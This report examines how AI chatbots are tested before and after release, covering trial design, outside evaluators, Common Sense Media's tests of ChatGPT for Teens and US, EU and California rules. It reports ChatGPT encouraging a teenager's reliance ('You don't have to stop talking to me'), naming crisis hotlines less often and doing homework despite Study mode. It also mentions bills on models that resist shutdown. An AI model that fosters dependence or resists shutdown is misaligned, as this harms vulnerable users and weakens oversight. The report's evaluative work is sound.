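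Drug regulators also accept some indirect measures, called surrogate endpoints. Carpenter's example is a cancer drug that the FDA approves because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. This is reasonable only if smaller tumours predict longer lives, and he argues that regulators must then follow up. AI companies' tests of emotional reliance are also indirect measures, but researchers have not yet shown that better scores mean healthier users. A few large trials could show this, and companies could then rely on the cheaper tests for later models with more confidence.

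*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, urges AI companies to monitor all their models for mental health risks after release, including models not intended for clinical use. This would closely resemble the checks made on drugs after approval.

But a chatbot, unlike a drug, may change while researchers study it. *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that the FDA can take up to 30 days to review a request to begin a phase of human trials, and that each phase builds on the last, so the whole process takes years. Training a leading AI model takes months. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Kids are in crisis. Could chatbot therapy help?* quotes Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher at Dartmouth College, as saying that the FDA "wasn't built for these types of tools". Companies that try to satisfy the agency spend time and money, while new consumer chatbots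 appear every week without having to satisfy it.

The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease, in a particular dose and form. People use the same chatbot for recipes, code, essays and grief, and a company cannot run a trial for each use. This variety also makes it hard to weigh benefits against harms. Doctors accept hair loss from a cancer drug because the cancer is worse, but a chatbot does not treat one illness that its harms can be compared with, so it is hard to decide how much loneliness would be acceptable in return for help with homework.

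Even when the use is clear, the outcome may be hard to measure. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, contrasts software that detects an abnormal heartbeat with chatbots used for mental health, where researchers depend on people's own reports of depression or suicidal thoughts.

### Has any developer run such a trial?

No major developer appears to have published a randomized trial that gave some ordinary people a new general-purpose model before its release, had others wait, and measured the effects on their lives. A company may have run one privately.

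Google came closest with the health trial mentioned above. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. An ethics board approved the study, participants gave consent, and the researchers registered it publicly. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one with detailed instructions for preparing a patient, in a standard or concise version.

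The detailed instructions helped, with 73.8% of the people who used them saying they felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the simpler chatbot. Three doctors who did not know the study's design reviewed 272 of the conversations and rated both kinds about equally safe. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, which is another reason not to treat users' approval as a measure of quality.

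This was a real trial of a product on consenting people, but it was narrower than a trial before a major release would be. Google's researchers wrote new instructions for an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared two ways of using it, with no group that went without a chatbot. They also learned little about what happened later, because a survey two weeks afterwards got only 95 responses, just 59 of them from people who had seen a doctor in the meantime.

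### Consent before and after launch

Trial participants know they are taking part in research. They can read about the known risks and payment in advance, and an ethics board has considered whether those terms are fair. Someone also watches for harm, as when Penda quickly reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event during its rollout.

People who use a chatbot after launch have agreed only to terms of service, which is much weaker consent than trial participants give. They may not know that the company has changed the model or put them in an A/B test. No independent board reviews the results, and the company has no preset rule for when it must stop. In a Psychiatric Times interview with the psychiatrist Frances (2026), two specialists in testing chatbots called it "unconscionable to treat the public like experimental guinea pigs".

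In some respects, though, the public gets more protection than a small trial could offer. OpenAI's software scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so it can catch dangers that a group of 67,000 would not reveal. Users can also stop using the product whenever they like, and most get something useful from it immediately.

A comparison group after launch raises a question of consent, because some users have to keep the old version. The company could ask users in advance whether they would join long studies, and assign only those who agreed. A trial also gives researchers a list of participants, whom they could warn if they later discovered a danger.

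### Is the delay worth it?

Every week that a company holds back a better system, people go without its benefits. Some of those benefits may be important, such as better responses to suicidal users. Carpenter warns that regulators who think only about what can go wrong will keep useful drugs off the market.

Suppose a new model would give the public one unit of benefit a week for a year, but has a one in ten chance of causing a serious, slow harm. A 13-week closed trial that always detects the harm would delay release and forgo 13 units of benefit. The trial is worthwhile only if the harm would outweigh 130 units of benefit, which is two and a half times the benefit for the whole year.

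The company could instead release the model at once and keep 0.2% of users on the old one, which would lose about 0.1 units over the year. If the comparison reveals the harm after 13 weeks and the company then withdraws the model, it prevents three-quarters of the harm. The comparison group is worth keeping if the harm would exceed about 1.4 units. These figures assume that harm builds up evenly and stops on withdrawal, so they overstate the value of the comparison group when the harm is a death. They still suggest that a company should save closed trials for changes it has a specific reason to fear, and keep a comparison group after launch much more often.

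Rivals will probably not wait for a company that runs a closed trial. For this reason, the policy paper *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes that companies should have to prove a companion chatbot safe before selling it, and that regulators should be able to recall those already on sale. A rule for all companies would remove the competitive disadvantage, but it could also favour large ones. Timo Minssen, a law professor interviewed by Microsoft Research, notes that trials of high-risk medical devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is hard for a small firm. A company can keep a comparison group after launch without its rivals' cooperation, because nearly all its customers get the new version immediately.

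Volunteers also differ from the public. Of the 5,960 people who enrolled in Google's trial, 1,656 started a conversation and 802 remained in the main analysis. Tan and colleagues think their participants were probably more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than most patients. Researchers can recruit more older or poorer people, or give them more weight in the analysis, but they cannot correct for a kind of person who never signs up. Random waves that cover every user would avoid this problem for anything the company can measure automatically, but not for surveys, which many people do not answer.

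Whether to include the people most at risk is a harder choice. Google excluded anyone with a known mental health disorder, which protected them but left their reactions unknown. Once a general chatbot is released, the same people can use it with no clinician watching, so keeping them out of trials protects them only until then. Researchers could start with people at low risk and add people with a history of mental illness only after the early results looked safe, with doctors in regular contact. Some of those people might still be harmed. Knowingly exposing them to that risk is easiest to defend if the company intends to let everyone use the system anyway.

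### Harms that appear only when everyone has the system

A trial that randomly assigns individuals can miss harms that spread between people, however many it enrols. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this point about research on teenagers. Most trials pay a few people to quit social media while their friends stay on it, but critics of social media worry about what happened when nearly every teenager joined.

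Suppose a student, Alice, sees friends for 10 hours a week if nobody has a chatbot, 9.5 hours if only she has one, and 7 hours if everybody does, because her friends are also staying at home. A small trial before release would measure the effect of giving a chatbot to Alice alone, a loss of half an hour a week. The effect of giving one to everyone would be a loss of three hours.

A trial after release would not measure this difference. If Alice gave up her chatbot while her friends kept theirs, she might see them for 7.2 hours instead of 7, and researchers would conclude that chatbots have little effect on time with friends.

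Researchers can partly solve this by assigning whole groups. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a medical chatbot that randomised doctors as well as patients. Only some patients of 117 doctors got the chatbot, and no patients of another 62 doctors did. If patients without the chatbot fared differently between the two groups of doctors, the researchers could infer that seeing patients who had it changed how doctors treated all their patients.

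A trial with students would most naturally assign whole schools. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each adds less information than a person chosen separately. If schools have 1,000 pupils and 1% of the variation in loneliness lies between schools, the trial would need about 11 times as many people as one that assigned individuals. To detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, it would need about 17,000 pupils in each group, or roughly 17 schools. A large company could afford this, though it would need the consent of parents as well as pupils.

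Felton notes that even such a trial would be imperfect, because pupils have friends at other schools and many would not keep to their assigned group. It would also miss changes in larger institutions. If universities stopped setting essays because most applicants had chatbots, this would affect pupils in both groups, so comparing their schools would show no difference.

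## What do outside evaluators and governments check before release?

A company that tests its own product chooses the questions, grades the answers and decides who sees the results. An independent evaluation, run by a body the developer does not control, can correct for this. Outsiders may ask questions the company overlooked or would rather avoid, and they lose no revenue if a launch is delayed. They can also publish a bad result, whereas Meta was free to leave its 2020 study of Facebook users unpublished.

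Before release, though, outsiders can usually test a system only with the company's permission. After release they need only an account.

### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a biology nonprofit, five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

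Evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power", according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. An evaluator who turns down four days of access may get no access at all. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. This would solve the problem of short notice, because evaluators could watch a model during its development. But Anthropic's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, so it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. The two companies'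 press releases did not mention this.

Evaluators that take no fees can also have reasons to stay on good terms with a company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It takes no other payment from them and controls its own methods.

Measuring how models behave would be hard even with more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a whole product or several agents working together. "It's a mess," she told NPR. Mallen still thinks the tests have taught researchers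 something important, and he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal of their own.

### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT but has different settings, instructions, warning systems and menus. It is for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised help with learning instead of quick answers, alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence. The announcement mentioned expert advice and OpenAI's own evaluations, but no outside test.

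Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, had not been able to test ChatGPT for Teens by launch day. That day, its specialists Torney and Radesky published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how easily a student could get around the homework reminders, how long alerts took to reach parents, and how often the system failed to send one.

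Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts that adult testers sent while posing as teenagers. The testers sent about half of the prompts between 13 July and 17 August, for a review of ChatGPT that had already begun, and then repeated the same tests on the new version between 25 August and 28 September. The organisation rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

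For mental health, three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
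| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six replies. If each round of tests were a separate sample of 201 replies, the rate would typically move by about four percentage points by chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to explain by chance, especially because it came mostly from a few subjects. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, where a hotline is most clearly needed, the rate fell from 88% to 77%.

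The new version did better on some subjects, naming a hotline in 58% of replies about drugs and alcohol, up from 4%. The clinicians judged many of its answers sound. For example, it refused to tell a 13-year-old the smallest number of calories she could eat, and urged her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. It consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that some of the change may come from the new default models OpenAI gave ChatGPT in August, rather than from the teen settings. It could have tested this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If hotline referrals had fallen equally for adults, the new models would be the more likely cause. Engineers need to know the cause to fix the fault.

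### Alerts, homework and age

For one test of ChatGPT's parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. The testers played four characters, aged 13 to 17, who were struggling with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. They talked with ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour, and made the danger explicit from the first few messages. No parent account received an alert.

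The organisation received four alerts in its wider tests, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis message and another three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. None of the alerts included the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more as similar conversations continued.

In the simpler homework tests, testers uploaded assignments and asked ChatGPT to do them. With Study mode on, ChatGPT is supposed to give hints, but it often displayed a button marked "Show me the answer". Parents can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting the word "@study" from a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder to study properly in 91% of attempts, but it did the homework in all 80 attempts,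 up from about 80% before the launch.

The testers also posed as teenagers claiming to be adults, sending about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The messages mentioned middle school, puberty and, in some cases, being 13. ChatGPT replied as if to a 13-year-old but never turned on the teenage protections. OpenAI also estimates age from how long an account has existed and how it is used, so the protections might turn on for a real child after a longer time. Still, the result supports the earlier concern about Astra's system card, whose scores for under-18s assume that the protections are on.

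Some of the faults concerned the chatbot's manner. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, and found that most replies were much the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, both versions replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In another conversation, the tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI was apparently testing a new version on someone who appeared to be a child in a psychotic episode.

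### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI said that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work, mainly because of its timing. Alerts can begin only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and most of the tests "may have begun and concluded" before then, according to the company's statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). OpenAI also suggested that a technical problem may have delayed some alerts.

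Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion. The strength of its evidence depends heavily on how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which the published report does not give. If OpenAI's system sent an alert after half of all such conversations, the chance of seeing no alerts would be 3% with five of those accounts and 25% with two.

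The delay also weakens the organisation's explanation for the missing alerts, which was that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. An account that testers had used for weeks had also been linked for far longer than three hours, so either its history or the time since linking could explain the alerts it received. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI turned on the alerts for that subject only on 10 September, more than three weeks after announcing them.

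In objecting, OpenAI also admitted that alerts have a three-hour delay after accounts are linked. The company mentioned the delay on its help pages only after Common Sense Media raised the problem, so a parent who linked the accounts on the evening they became worried could not have known that no alert would come that night. The objection doesn't affect the findings on hotlines, homework or age, because those tests didn't depend on alerts.

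The two sides disagree about homework for a different reason. In Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026), OpenAI said it designed Study mode with experts and teenagers to give students agency in their learning. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, replied that a button offering the answer has nothing to do with agency. More testing could not settle the disagreement, since both sides agree on what the button does.

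Common Sense Media's evidence has other weaknesses. The organisation did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other, tested only from the San Francisco area, and left out voice conversations. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that did the work. OpenAI could check the draft for factual errors but had no say over the rating, and the harsh result suggests that the funding did not make the institute lenient.

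### What the same test could have changed before launch

Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told Indiana Public Media (*ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, 2026) that OpenAI had rushed the launch without thorough testing. He cannot know what the company tested internally, but outsiders could have found several of these faults before the launch without any teenage users. A tester would need a few minutes to delete "@study" and an afternoon to find out whether a new account sends an alert. OpenAI would then have either shortened the three-hour delay or told parents about it from the beginning.

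The hotline result would probably have been the most useful to the engineers. An evaluator with early access could have sent the 201 prompts to both versions on the same day, with the same underlying model. A fall from 33% to 23% would then clearly have come from the new settings, and OpenAI could have changed its instructions to the model and run the test again.

OpenAI would probably have kept the "Show me the answer" button, since it chose the design deliberately. But with an outside report on launch day, parents could have learned what the button does before they relied on Study mode.

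Waiting for the second round of tests, which took about five weeks, would have pushed the launch from mid-August to late September, after the start of the school year. In the meantime, teenagers would have kept using the earlier ChatGPT, which named hotlines more often but was less likely to tell them to talk to an adult. On this evidence, the delay would have done them little harm.

Tests with invented teenagers can't show whether the alerts help real ones. A parent who gets an alert may save a child's life. But one of the characters in the tests had an abusive father, and she told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if it contacted him. Some teenagers may also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports to their parents, which could be good or bad depending on whether they then talk to someone else. OpenAI could study this by following families who agreed to take part, some with alerts and some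 without. On the day Common Sense Media published its rating, OpenAI released figures showing that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT. These figures are useful, but they don't measure how those users were doing.

### What the US government tests

The American government has begun to test some models before release, mainly for hacking ability. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

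Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the agencies had finished the framework by their deadline.

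Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework to require licences or government approval for new models. Thirty days is still far longer than the six calendar days SecureBio had with Astra, and the NSA doesn't depend on AI companies for money. But the public cannot see the tests, the threshold or the results. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, should check the agency's work.

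The government also asked the companies for promises, and on 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Such an auditor would mostly examine how a company manages risk, so it might never examine how a chatbot talks to a 14-year-old.

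### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

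Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is reasonable for tests for hacking and weapons, but testing whether a chatbot gives a teenager a hotline number requires no security clearance.

Another House proposal relies more on private auditors. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, and independent organisations overseen by the Department of Commerce would audit them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would override state laws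 on AI models for three years but preserve state laws on how people use AI, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) explains. It would probably preserve state rules on chatbots for children, though courts might have to decide.

Trahan and Obernolte also wrote a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

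Some proposals on catastrophic risk would apply only after something goes wrong. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days, such as a model resisting shutdown or someone stealing its parameters, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

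Congress had not settled on an approach by 1 December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress meets in January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, two of the states suing OpenAI, so new officials will inherit those suits.

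### Europe and the states

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

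Companies may sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. These rules cover some effects on ordinary people, but companies do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a chatbot, and the Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, as NPR notes.

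California regulates both kinds of risk, in separate laws. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its risks that states how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any.

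The other law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and took effect at the same time. A company that offers one must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Users injured by a violation can sue. The requirements apply from the day a chatbot is released, but no official checks it before then.

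Courts can also impose safeguards after a product has been in use for years. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports.

### Does the law act early only for catastrophe?

The table shows the position at the beginning of December 2026.

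| Measure | Status | Harms it covers | Does it act before release? | Must anyone study effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Hacking | Yes, for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Dangerous capabilities, systems that ignore human intentions | Possibly, since auditors assess general safety practices | No |
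| American AI Security Act | Bill | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Yes, for 30 to 60 days | No |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Catastrophic risks | Yes, through published safety reports | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Loss of control, theft of models, cyberattacks, weapons | Mostly not, since reports follow the discovery of a danger | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Partly, since developers must evaluate models but need no approval | No specific duty to run studies of users |
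| California's SB 53 | Law | Catastrophic risks | Partly, through a report at release | No |
| California's SB 243 | Law | Suicide, sexual content for minors, long sessions | It sets requirements, but nobody checks them before release | No, though companies must count crisis referrals |

When governments act before release, they mostly do so to prevent catastrophe. Officials who examine a model in advance, or would under a bill, look for help with hacking or weapons. The everyday harms in the table fall mainly under rules that states or injured users enforce after release. But some rules about catastrophe also work only after release, and the EU's concern with manipulation extends to a system's effects on people's beliefs.

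Some of this difference is justified. A model that helps attackers shut down a power grid could do irreversible damage on its first day, while a chatbot that gives away homework answers does damage more slowly. The NSA can also measure hacking directly, by checking whether a model breaks into a test computer. Experts disagree much more about how a chatbot should talk to an unhappy teenager, and many Americans would not want the government to decide what a chatbot may say.

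Nobody outside a company has to check a product for children before its launch. Common Sense Media's second round of tests took about as long as the government may spend testing a model's hacking abilities. A rule could let outsiders test such a product for 30 days and publish the results, while the company still decides whether to launch. Parents would then know what the safeguards do, and officials would not have to set a standard for the chatbot's speech.

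Such a rule would have to cover products as well as models. ChatGPT for Teens was a set of features built around models that OpenAI already offered. The American AI Security Act would apply only to new or substantially changed models, so even if the bill had been law in August, OpenAI could probably have launched ChatGPT for Teens without review.
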